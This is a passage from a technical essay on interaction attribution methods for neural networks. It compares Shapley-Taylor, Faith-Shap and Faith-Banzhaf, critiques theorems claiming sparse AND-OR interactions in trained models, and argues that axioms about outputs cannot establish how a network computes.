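| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |

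The differences grow with the size of the interaction. In a twenty-way AND game, the pair scores add up to 1 under Shapley-Taylor, about 2.7 under Faith-Shap and 10 under n-Shapley values. In the last two, negative scores for single players bring the total down to 1.

For any value function, Faith-Shap starts from the dividend of S and adds a correction for the groups that are too large for the list:

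φ(S) = I(S) + (−1)^(k − s) · [s/(k + s)] · C(k, s) · Σ [C(t − 1, k)/C(t + k − 1, k + s)] I(T),

summed over all groups T that contain S and have more than k members, where s and t are the sizes of S and T.

Faith-Shap needs a fifth condition to be unique, because Shapley-Taylor satisfies the same four axioms. The fifth condition is that the scores solve a regression, which excludes Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as a way to get uniqueness without adding a less natural axiom, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, call the regression requirement the "faithfulness axiom", which seems the fairer description. This requirement is easier to motivate than interaction distribution.

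### The meaning of "faithful", and Faith-Banzhaf

In their abstract, Tsai and colleagues describe Shapley values as the coefficients of "the most faithful linear approximation" to the value function. Faith-Shap is faithful in the same sense. For a given k and given weights, its scores fit the outputs on masked inputs at least as closely as any other list of scores. The adding and flipping networks from the first section have the same table v, so they get the same Faith-Shap scores.

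The best fit can also be poor. In the majority game with three inputs, for example, the output is 1 when at least two inputs are visible and 0 otherwise. Faith-Shap with k = 2 gives each single input 1/3 and each pair 0. The scores add up to 1/3 when one input is visible and 2/3 when two are, but the true outputs are 0 and 1. No other scores for single inputs and pairs fit better under Faith-Shap's weights.

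Different weights lead to a different best fit. Faith-Banzhaf gives all 2ⁿ sets the same weight, so it has the highest R² of any list with the same maximum order when every mask is equally likely. In the three-way AND game with k = 2, it has a constant of 1/8, single scores of −1/4 and pair scores of 1/2. All eight predictions are off by 1/8, and the prediction for the full input is 7/8 instead of 1. The squared errors add up to 1/8, compared with 1/6 for Faith-Shap, whose exact total requires more error on the other inputs. Faith-Banzhaf is therefore closer by this measure, although Kim and Lee recommend Faith-Shap as the principled choice when the fidelity of an explanation matters.

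Faith-Banzhaf can't satisfy efficiency, because its weights are finite. Tsai and colleagues instead characterise it with generalized 2-efficiency, which extends the merging rule behind the Banzhaf interaction index to groups. If we merge inputs i and j into one, then for any set S of k − 1 other inputs, the score of S with the merged input must equal the score of S with i plus the score of S with j.

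In the four-way AND game with k = 2, Faith-Banzhaf gives {a, c} and {b, c} a score of 1/4 each. If we merge a and b, the game becomes three-way, and the pair of the merged input and c scores 1/2, the sum of the two earlier scores, as generalized 2-efficiency requires. Faith-Shap also gives this pair 1/2, but its two scores before the merge add up to 3/5. Tsai and colleagues prove that, with three or more inputs, Faith-Banzhaf is the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and generalized 2-efficiency. Its top-order scores equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index. For text, the choice is between Faith-Shap, whose scores add up to the prediction, and Faith-Banzhaf, whose scores change predictably when a tokenizer splits a word in two.

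All the indices in the next table satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. The entries are for maximum orders from 2 to n − 1. They follow Tsai and colleagues, except for the n-Shapley row.

| Index | Efficiency | Recursion | Generalized 2-efficiency | Interaction distribution | Solves a weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | yes | no | no |
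| n-Shapley values | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | yes | no | yes |

### Eleven people on one task

Tsai and colleagues make their case against Shapley-Taylor with an invented game of diminishing returns. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each worker adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair of workers costs p, because they may fail to cooperate. A team of s people therefore earns s − p · s(s − 1)/2 if s is at least 2, and nothing otherwise. With k = 2, the scores are:

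| Index | Single, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Single, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |

Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about −p, and Faith-Shap comes close. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because someone working alone earns nothing, and splits the full team's payoff equally among the 55 pairs. For p = 0.1 the payoff is 5.5, so each pair scores +0.1, even though each pairing lowers the payoff. For p = 0.2 the full team earns 11 − 11 = 0, so every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, although a team of five earns 3.

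A defender of Shapley-Taylor could reply that its single score of 0 is what a person working alone actually earns, whereas Faith-Shap's scores imply 0.95. Tsai and colleagues admit that 0 might seem a good value. The zeros at p = 0.2 match the Shapley values in that game, which are also all zero because there is no net payoff to divide. If we raise k to 3, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1.8 instead of 0, and each triple −0.6.

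The game has interactions above pairs, although Tsai and colleagues mistakenly describe it as having none. Three people earn 3 − 3p, the three pairs among them have dividends of 2 − p each, and the single dividends are zero, so the dividend of the triple is −3. The dividends are +4 for groups of four, −5 for groups of five, and so on up to −11 for the full team. These higher-order dividends come from the rule that one person alone earns nothing. Without that rule, the dividends would be the expected answers of 1 and −p, so the example favours indices that give the rule little weight.

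Shapley-Taylor does better on other games. In the three-input majority game, it gives each pair 1/3 and each single input 0, whereas Faith-Shap gives each pair 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the Shapley-Taylor result reasonable because one input alone never forms a majority. Shapley-Taylor also does better on their model with a bonus of c when all three inputs are present, where it gives the expected 1 for each input and c/3 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives 1 − c/6 and c/2, as n-Shapley values do.

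Baniecki and colleagues further support the Shapley-Taylor index by proving that two inputs' influences on each other's Shapley values, as measured by their scheme, always add up to the Shapley-Taylor score for the pair. For k = 2, the index can therefore be derived without the interaction distribution axiom.

I still side with Tsai and colleagues when the value function comes from a neural network. The lone worker then corresponds to a sentence with all but one word blanked out, and the network may never have been trained on anything like it. Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 takes its single scores entirely from such inputs, and because of efficiency, any odd behaviour on them also affects the pair scores. Faith-Shap only reduces the problem, since it also gives nearly blank inputs a high weight.

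Tsai and colleagues found a related problem when they explained a BERT language model's ratings of film reviews. Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and Shapley interaction identified similar pairs of words. In "I have Never forgot this movie", for example, Faith-Shap gave "Never" and "forgot" negative scores individually but scored the pair +0.818. However, only Faith-Shap's single-word scores seemed meaningful to them. They judged the scores by whether they made sense to a reader, so this is evidence about plausibility.

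### Computing the scores

At first, Faith-Shap also took fewer model runs to estimate than the Shapley-Taylor and Shapley interaction indices. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by regression on a sample of masked inputs, and the other two by sampling random orders. For reviews of 15 words, bringing the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001 took about 890 runs for Faith-Shap, about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and about 4,000 for Shapley interaction.

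Work from 2026 has made computing time a weaker reason to prefer one index. Kim and Lee rearrange the Faith-Shap formula so that a computer can process one input at a time. For 20 inputs, their program computes exact scores for sets of up to three inputs in about eight seconds. But it needs the complete table of outputs, which has more than a million entries at that size, and they put the practical limit at around 25 inputs.

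Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, avoid the full table. They run the network on a sample of masked inputs, train a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculate the trees' scores exactly. They derive formulas for Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, among others, so the same trees can be used to calculate all of them. The method works with more than a thousand inputs.

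The resulting scores describe the trees, so they apply to the network only as far as the trees approximate it. Thies and colleagues can estimate the difference and add it back, but the estimate gets noisy as the number of inputs and the order increase. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. They also computed Faith-Banzhaf scores for CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image, with about 60 to 72 inputs. There, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

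### Agreement at full order

Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all equal the Harsanyi dividends when k = n. For Shapley-Taylor, the formula gives the dividend for every group below the maximum order, and at the maximum order the only group that contains N is N itself. For Faith-Shap, the correction disappears because no group has more than n members. The regression also gives the dividends, because they are the only 2ⁿ scores that fit all 2ⁿ outputs exactly. This exact fit is the best one whatever the regression weights, so Faith-Banzhaf equals the dividends too.

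The four shared axioms alone don't guarantee this agreement, since they also allow the index that gives each input its Shapley value and every larger group zero.

At k = 1, the three efficient indices all reduce to the Shapley value. At larger k, every input still ends up with its Shapley value if we divide each group's score equally among its members. In the three-way AND game, each input belongs to two pairs, so Shapley-Taylor gives it 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 and Faith-Shap gives it −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3. The totals must match because equal division turns any index that satisfies the four shared axioms into a single-input score that also satisfies them, and the Shapley value is the only such score. The efficient indices therefore give each input the same total credit, but split it differently between the input alone and the groups it belongs to.

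Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that for the Faith-Shap regression this remains true whichever groups we include. The choice is harmless for their purpose, which is to estimate Shapley values more accurately, but it can make the interaction scores themselves misleading. Suppose we explain the three-way AND game with the three single inputs and only one pair, {a, b}. The regression gives a and b −1/6 each, c 1/3, and the pair 1. Splitting the pair's score equally between a and b still gives every input a total of 1/3. But leaving out the other two pairs has doubled this pair's score from 1/2 to 1, and c now appears to act alone, although it does nothing without a and b.

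When the list includes all groups up to order k, the efficient indices differ only in how they distribute the dividends above that order. If those dividends are all zero, Faith-Shap reproduces every masked output exactly, as Kim and Lee note. If they are large, as in the eleven-person game, the choice of index can change the sign of a pair's score.

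## What the sparsity theorems prove

The efficient indices disagree only about the dividends of groups too large for the list, so they would all agree on a network that had no such dividends. No axiom can guarantee that a network has none, because an axiom restricts only the rule that computes the scores, and a rule that satisfies linearity or efficiency does so for every value function. Sparsity depends on the table of masked outputs, which is sparse if a few scores nearly reproduce all of it. In a table of random numbers, hardly any dividend will be close to zero.

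Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has produced much of the work on sparse interactions. Ren and colleagues, who belong to the group, list three "axiomatic properties" of faithful inference patterns: sparsity, universal matching and transferability. Universal matching means that the dividends exactly match the masked outputs. Transferability means that inputs of the same category share their salient interactions, the ones whose absolute score exceeds a chosen threshold. Although the group calls all three properties axiomatic, only universal matching holds for any table of masked outputs, while sparsity and transferability are empirical claims about trained networks.

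Ren and colleagues also argue that transferability follows from the other two, because without it the number of patterns in the network would be "explosively large". This argument assumes that the total number of patterns is limited, which their theorems don't prove. A network could use thirty interactions on each of a million inputs and never use the same one twice.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) stated sparsity as an empirical remark in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, before there were theorems about it. They had found that 10 to 100 AND interactions were enough to approximate the outputs of most networks they tried.

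### Sparsity depends on which terms we count

Let x_i be 1 if input i is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. The AND term for a group is then the product of its x's, and the dividends are the coefficients of these products.

An OR of k inputs is 1 when at least one of them is visible. It is 0 only when all of them are masked, so it equals

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_k).

For two inputs, this multiplies out to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. In general, we get one product for each non-empty subset of the inputs, with coefficient +1 if the subset has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. An OR of k inputs therefore becomes 2^k − 1 AND terms. For ten inputs that is 1,023 terms, and none is small enough to drop because every coefficient has magnitude 1.

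Parity is worse. Suppose a network reverses its reading of a review at every negation, as it should for "never fails to impress", and outputs 1 when the number of visible negations is odd and 0 when it is even. Each visible negation turns the factor (1 − 2x_i) from 1 into −1, so the output is

½ − ½(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2x_k).

When we multiply this out, a group of s inputs gets a dividend of size 2^(s − 1), with a sign that alternates as s increases. With two negations, each one alone has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −2. With ten, the full group has a dividend of −512, although the output stays between 0 and 1.

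Kang and colleagues use a Fourier transform built from products of the factors (1 − 2x_i), so parity needs only a constant and one Fourier term. An AND of k inputs is a single dividend, but it needs 2^k Fourier terms of size 1/2^k, including the constant. We get these terms by replacing each x_i with ½ − ½(1 − 2x_i) and multiplying out. The table below leaves out constants.

| Function of ten inputs | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
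|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all ten | 1 | 1,023, each of size 1 | 1,023, each of size 1/1,024 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023, each of size 1 | 1 | 1,023, each of size 1/1,024 |
| Parity of all ten | 1,023, of sizes 1 to 512 | 1,023, of sizes 1 to 512 | 1, of size 1/2 |

Whether a network has sparse interactions depends on which terms we count (AND, OR or Fourier), but the maximum order does not. Any of these terms for a group of inputs can be rewritten using the other kinds of term for the same group and its subsets, so a function with no AND terms above order d has no OR or Fourier terms above order d either.

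Kang and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues' theorem about AND terms as part of their evidence that networks are sparse in Fourier terms. The inference is reasonable when each AND term involves few inputs, because thirty AND terms of at most three inputs become at most 240 Fourier terms. But thirty AND terms of eight inputs each could need almost all of the 1,024 Fourier terms that ten inputs allow.

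Dividends are also more sensitive to noise than Fourier coefficients. A dividend of order s adds and subtracts 2^s outputs. If each output contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in a tenth-order dividend has a standard deviation of 0.32. A Fourier coefficient averages over all 1,024 outputs, which reduces the noise to about 0.0003. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform because an earlier algorithm that looked for sparse dividends amplified the noise too much to work in practice.

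### Combining AND and OR terms

Since an OR makes a long list of ANDs and an AND makes a long list of ORs, it's natural to allow both. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give "take it easy" as an example of an AND, because the phrase means "calm down" only when all three words are present. Their example of an OR is "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make a review negative. The OR interaction of a group S is

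I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N \ L), summed over all subsets L of S,

where v(N \ L) is the output when only the inputs in L are masked. It is a dividend with the roles of masked and unmasked inputs swapped, apart from the minus sign in front.

Li and Zhang prove that the OR interactions are the only scores that reproduce every masked output using OR terms alone, just as the dividends are the only ones that do so using AND terms alone. When both kinds of term are allowed, the scores are no longer unique, because there are twice as many scores as outputs. They split the value function into two parts, ½v(S) + p(S) and ½v(S) − p(S), and explain the first with AND terms and the second with OR terms. The scores match every output exactly, whatever values p(S) takes.

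The phrase "not bad" from the first section, with outputs 0, −1, −2 and 1, has all of these exact explanations:

| Explanation | "not" | "bad" | AND of both | OR of both | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| OR terms only | 3 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 9 |
| First mixture | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Second mixture | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 5 |

Single words have only one column because an AND of one input and an OR of one input are the same thing.

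To choose among the explanations, Li and Zhang minimise the sum of the absolute scores, known as the L1 norm. LASSO, a standard regression method, uses the same penalty. The ideal objective would be the number of non-zero scores, but minimising it is a hard search problem. Minimising the L1 norm is much easier and tends to set many scores to exactly zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the same division and objective to language models.

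For "not bad", the L1 objective rules out the first two rows but doesn't distinguish between the last two. Both reach the minimum of 5, as does every blend of them. In one, "not" has no effect of its own, and in the other it makes the phrase more positive. They tie because the AND and the OR of two inputs always add up to x₁ + x₂. A network that adds 1 for each of two words therefore has two equally good explanations under this objective. One gives each word its own score, and the other uses an AND interaction and an OR interaction, even though neither word changes the effect of the other in this network.

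The selection step also breaks linearity. For the two-input value functions x₁x₂, −x₁ and −x₂, the L1 objective gives one score each, which is 1 for the AND and −1 for each single input. The three functions sum to the negative of an OR, for which the objective gives only an OR score of −1. Linearity would require the three separate scores. Li and Zhang list linearity among seven axioms that dividends satisfy, but scores selected by an L1 search can violate it.

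Researchers can shorten the list further in two ways. The first is to allow a small error in each output. Li and Zhang suggest up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅), and Ren and colleagues allow 4%. The second is to adjust the baseline. Ren, Li and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on the baseline values as well as on the network, and they search within a small range around the average input for baselines that make the dividends sparser. The match stays exact for any baseline, so this search does not worsen the fit. Both are sensible ways to get a readable explanation, but part of the resulting sparsity comes from the procedure.

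### The 2024 theorem

In the theorem of Ren and colleagues, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, all interactions are AND interactions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of exactly m inputs. It measures how far the output rises, on average, when m inputs are visible. The theorem has three premises:

- No group of more than M inputs has a non-zero dividend.
- ū(m) never falls as m increases.
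- There is a constant p such that ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is at most m.

The argument for the first premise is that an AND of 100 image patches would vanish as soon as one patch was masked, so a network that relied on such a pattern would be overfitted. The other two premises describe a network that can handle partly masked inputs. Its confidence rises as more of the input is shown and doesn't fall too much when less is shown. Showing half of the inputs must preserve at least half of the average rise in confidence if p = 1, and at least a quarter of it if p = 2.

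The proof works with order sums. Let A(k) be the sum of the dividends of all groups of k inputs. A particular group of k inputs lies inside a random set of m inputs with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] A(k), summed over k from 1 to M.

The curve ū therefore determines the order sums. Under the second and third premises, the curve lies between 0 and m^p · ū(1). Ren and colleagues use these bounds to derive an expression for A(k) that grows roughly like n^(p + δ), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

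The last step turns order sums into a count. Call an interaction salient if its absolute value is at least τ, and let R(k) be the number of salient interactions of order k. Their absolute values add up to at least τR(k). Positive and negative dividends partly cancel in A(k), so the proof needs a cancellation factor η(k), which is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute dividends of order k. This gives

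R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|).

If p is close to 1, δ is small and η(k) is not tiny, the number of salient interactions grows about as fast as the number of inputs, and far more slowly than the number of possible groups.

The theorem does not guarantee that δ is small. The limit on δ depends on a weighted combination of the order sums' leading coefficients, and δ can grow as this combination approaches zero. One example is a function of ten inputs that computes the OR of nine of them. The tenth input has no effect, so the group of all ten has a dividend of zero and the first premise holds with M = 9. The average rise is 0.9 when one input is visible and 1 when two or more are, so the second premise holds, and the third holds with p = 0.152. But 511 of the 1,024 groups have dividends of magnitude 1, so the table is far from sparse. The bound still holds because the exponent p + δ is about 2.1.

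The first premise would rule this out if M were small. With M = 3 and n = 10 inputs, only 175 groups could interact, regardless of the other premises. But in their numerical comparison, Ren and colleagues set M = 9 with n = 10, which excludes one of the 1,024 groups.

A table can also be sparse without meeting the premises. If a network responds only to the full idiom "kick the bucket" in a longer sentence, it has only one nonzero dividend. Showing any one word alone never changes the output, so ū(1) = 0, and no value of p satisfies the third premise. Ren and colleagues mean the premises as sufficient conditions, and say they aim to identify common conditions for sparsity, not to guarantee it in every network.

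### Testing the premises and the bound

Ren and colleagues tested how often the premises hold in three language models, using a thousand sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The models had to predict the next word. In each sentence, the researchers chose ten meaningful words as inputs and left the rest visible throughout. They counted an interaction as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

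| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the average output never falls | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

Ren and colleagues got these high percentages after discarding sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the", and sentences where unmasking all ten words raised the output by less than a set amount. A curve that never falls is more likely when it ends well above where it starts, and the percentages apply only to sentences on which the model was already fairly confident.

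Sentences that fail the second premise have more salient interactions, but still only 80 out of 1,024. The theorem doesn't cover these sentences, so something else must account for their sparsity.

The third premise held with p between about 0.9 and 1.5. For the first premise, Ren and colleagues show that high-order interactions were usually close to zero in all three models. But for that measurement they extracted both AND and OR interactions and removed small amounts of noise from the outputs. An OR of eight words would then appear as a single OR term, whereas expressing it with only AND terms, as the theorem requires, would take 255 of them. The measurement supports the view that a list of AND and OR terms can be short, but it does not directly test the premise.

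The bounds are four to seven times the actual counts, but a bound of 293 still excludes most of the 1,024 possible groups. The more serious problem is that the actual counts could not have exceeded the bounds, whether or not the premises held. By definition, |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| is the sum of the absolute dividends of order k. If we insert the measured η(k), the bound reduces to the claim that the number of dividends above τ is at most the sum of all absolute dividends divided by τ, which is true of any list of numbers.

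A limit on the number of salient interactions also doesn't limit the sum of the others. If 970 interactions each had 4% of the strength of the largest and all had the same sign, their sum would be almost 39 times the largest. Researchers therefore have to test whether the salient interactions alone nearly reproduce the outputs.

Later papers sometimes overstate what the theorem proves. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says Ren and colleagues proved that the number of interactions is relatively small, typically 50 to 150. The range of 50 to 150 comes from experiments, not from the proof.

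### The 2026 version

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou published a version for AND and OR interactions together, with two criteria in place of three premises. They drop the limit on the order of interactions. The first criterion, monotonicity, is that the average output v̄(k) over all masked inputs with k visible parts increases with k. The second is smoothness:

|v̄(k + 2) − 2v̄(k + 1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n,

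where C is a constant and the outputs are scaled so that v(∅) = 0 and v(N) is below 1. The expression on the left compares the gain from one additional visible input with the gain from the next. So the average benefit of seeing more can change gradually but not abruptly.

Smoothness excludes the OR of many inputs, because almost all of the rise in its average output comes with the first visible input. It also excludes an AND of all ten inputs, because the entire rise comes with the last one. Both functions are sparse, since each is a single term in a mixed AND-OR list. The new criteria are therefore again sufficient for sparsity at best, and not necessary.

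The bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M/(ηε).

Here ε is both the largest error the explanation may make on any masked input and the threshold for calling an interaction salient. M, which earlier stood for the maximum order, is now the smallest total of the absolute order sums, for AND and OR terms together, that reproduces the curve v̄ to within ε. The cancellation factor η is the total of the absolute order sums divided by the total of the absolute interactions. The reasoning is the same as in 2024. Each salient interaction contributes at least ε to the total of the absolute interactions, which equals the total of the absolute order sums divided by η. U is an upper bound only if the order sums in η are the ones that attain the minimum M. With larger order sums, the number of salient interactions could exceed U.

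Zhang, Ren and Lou estimate M by simulation instead of deriving a general formula. For each combination of n, C and ε, they generate 10,000 random curves that meet both criteria, compute M for each, and report the 95th percentile. This value is small compared with the 2^(n + 1) possible AND and OR terms. However, one random curve in twenty has a larger M, and the curves of real networks may be distributed differently from the random ones.

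The resulting bound can't be very tight. Even for a network that adds the same amount for each visible input, M is close to 1. In the paper's experiments, ε is 2% of the average change in output and η averages 0.376 on language models, so U is about 130. That is well below the 2,048 possible terms for ten inputs, but above the reported average of 10 to 79 salient interactions, depending on the model.

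Zhang, Ren and Lou tested the criteria on image networks by grouping the image features into 13 blocks and running the network on all 8,192 masked versions. They report that both criteria hold for most inputs across the models they tested. Because the proof uses only average outputs and does not refer to layers or weights, they attribute sparsity to the demands of the task rather than to the network's architecture, and suggest that other black-box systems may have it too. For the same reason, the theorem does not establish whether a sparse interaction is a step in the network's own computation.

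### Cancellation is measured, not derived

Neither theorem limits how strongly interactions of the same order can cancel, so the premises allow tables that are not sparse at all. For example, a network that adds 1 for each of ten visible inputs has an average rise of ū(m) = m and satisfies the 2024 premises with p = 1. Giving every group of two to nine inputs a large non-zero dividend leaves every average unchanged if the dividends of each order add up to zero. The network then still satisfies all three premises, with p = 1 and M = 9, but 1,022 of its 1,023 non-empty groups have non-zero dividends. The 2026 criteria also involve only averages, so the change doesn't affect whether the network meets them.

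This network differs from the original in η, which is 1 before the change and close to zero after it. Ren and colleagues concede that the bound is much higher when cancellation is nearly complete, but argue that it remains far below the number of possible groups unless η is exponentially small. With ten inputs, the bound has little room to rise and still stay far below that number, since there are only 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples.

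Zhang, Ren and Lou say they have not derived the distribution of η, but they measured it. It was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs on language models and more than 86.9% on image networks, where it averaged 0.247. An η of 0.247 multiplies the bound by four, and an η of 0.1 by ten.

These measurements are evidence that trained networks do not behave like the constructed example. But computing η for an input requires all of its interactions, and once we have them we can count the salient ones. The theorems therefore do little to help predict how many salient interactions a particular input has. They are more useful as a partial explanation of sparsity. If a network's confidence grows steadily as it receives more of the input, and its interactions do not cancel much, most of them must be small.

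### Where interactions are not sparse

Ren and colleagues list five situations in which AND interactions are not sparse:

1. The output contains random noise, which large dividends amplify.
2. The output depends only on whether the number of visible inputs is odd or even.
3. The network uses an OR of many inputs, such as recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches.
4. The output is periodic, such as the sine of the sum of the visible inputs.
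5. The task depends on every input, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an odd number of ones.

The last case was a small network trained on strings of ten digits until it classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. Its value of p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 1 for the language models. At p = 10, the third premise allows a half-masked input to keep less than a thousandth of the average rise, so it hardly restricts the curve.

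Except for noise, every case on the list can be described briefly in other terms. Parity is one Fourier term, the sky is one OR term, and the sine function takes an addition and one further operation. Ren and colleagues accept this for the sky, and propose treating such an OR as a single concept, removing it from the output, and looking for sparse AND interactions in the remainder. Li and Zhang's AND-OR method is similar.

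They treat parity differently, writing that it is not typical of classification because it has "no inference patterns". Parity lacks inference patterns only if "inference pattern" already means a sparse AND interaction. A network that goes through a string and reverses its answer at every 1 follows a clear rule, and a network that handles repeated negation correctly has to do something similar. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) are more careful. They say that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network has learned, and that their method projects whatever patterns the network has onto the space of such interactions.

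## Why axioms about outputs cannot settle how a network computes

Zhang, Ren and Lou describe their method as a projection, and different objects can have the same projection. The adding and flipping networks for "not bad" have the same scores, but only the adding network uses those scores as steps in its computation. A short argument shows that none of the axioms so far can rule out such cases.

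### The same-v argument

1. Every interaction index is a rule φ that depends only on the value function v.
2. Suppose networks A and B have the same value function. Then every index gives them the same scores.
3. Suppose also that these scores correspond to steps in A, but that B works by different steps. Then the scores are faithful to the computation in A and unfaithful to it in B.
4. An axiom excludes some rules. The rules that remain still depend only on v, so the same problem affects them.

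No set of axioms about φ can therefore guarantee that the scores are faithful to the computation of every network.

Step 3 requires pairs of networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, and we can build such a pair for any table of outputs. The gate network has one AND gate for each non-zero dividend, multiplies each gate's result by its dividend and adds the products. The lookup network has one unit for each of the 2ⁿ masked inputs, so ten inputs require 1,024 units. For each masked input, exactly one unit is active, and it outputs a stored number. The dividends describe the steps of the gate network but not those of the lookup network, however sparse the table is.

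The argument also covers mixed AND-OR lists selected with the L1 objective and baselines tuned for sparsity, because both come from outputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, extend it to any experiment that sets a system's input and reads its output. They compare a recurrent network, whose four noisy units feed back into one another, with a chain in which signals only move forward. For every input, the two systems have the same output probabilities at the delay at which they respond. But their integrated information, which a theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

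He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a forward-only twin with the same input-output behaviour at any chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can certify that the recurrent network is integrated. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, while recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

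Interaction scores may still be right about a particular trained network. Training might favour gate networks over lookup networks, and if it nearly always did, we could reasonably infer a network's steps from its scores. That would be a restricted version of the Model Assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described, in which trained networks with the same outputs use the same reasoning. Evidence for this assumption would have to come from examining the internal computation of networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to include both an algorithm that tracks the internal computation and an account of where the network implements it. A list of dividends is at most a candidate for the algorithm, and it doesn't show where the network implements it.

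### The axioms one at a time

Read informally, each axiom seems to be about what happens inside the network. For each axiom, and for sparsity, the table gives two networks with the same outputs and therefore the same dividends. As before, xᵢ is 1 if input i is visible and 0 if it is masked.

| Property | One network | Another network | Dividends of x₁, x₂ and the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | x₁ | (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ | 1, 0, 0 |
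| Symmetry | x₁ + x₂, capped at 1 | x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂ | 1, 1, −1 |
| Efficiency | 1 + x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | (1 + x₁)(1 + 2x₂) | 1, 2, 2 |
| Linearity | x₁ + x₂ | larger of the two + smaller of the two | 1, 1, 0 |
| Recursion | pass on x₂ if x₁ is visible | pass on x₁ if x₂ is visible | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sparsity | x₁x₂ | ((x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²)/2 | 0, 0, 1 |

**Dummy.** An input can score zero even though the network processes it. The network in the third column adds x₂ and then subtracts it again, so x₂ has no effect on the output and scores zero. But one unit holds x₁ + x₂ and another holds x₂ by itself. If further training weakened the subtraction by a tenth, x₂ would start to affect the output. In a network that rates loan applications, x₂ might be the applicant's sex. An auditor could correctly conclude from the zero that sex didn't change this output, but not that the network had never processed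 it.

Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "brilliant". One network adds up the evidence from both words and caps the total. Another uses "brilliant" only when "superb" is missing, because it multiplies the evidence from "brilliant" by (1 − x₁), where x₁ is 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if it is masked. On the full review this factor is zero, so "brilliant" contributes nothing to the second network's calculation. The two words are still interchangeable in the table of masked outputs, so the symmetry axiom requires equal scores. Equal scores are defensible if we want to know which words would have been enough for a positive rating, but misleading if we want to know which word the network used.

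**Efficiency** requires the scores to add up to the change in output, but a network can produce that change by multiplying. In the table, x₁ doubles the output and x₂ triples it, so together they raise it from 1 to 6. The dividends divide this rise of 5 into 1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 2 for the pair, although a network that multiplies never adds a separate 2 for the pair. If we explain the logarithm of the output instead, the scores become log 2 and log 3 and the interaction disappears, even though the network still computes its output the same way.

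*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates the linearity axiom by saying that attributions should "preserve any linearity within the network". But we can't recover the modules a network adds together from the scores of the whole network. For example, a network with binary inputs x₁ and x₂ might add one module that outputs the larger input to another that outputs the smaller. The first module is an OR, with an interaction score of −1, and the second is an AND, with a score of +1. The network's interaction score is therefore zero, even though both modules combine the two inputs.

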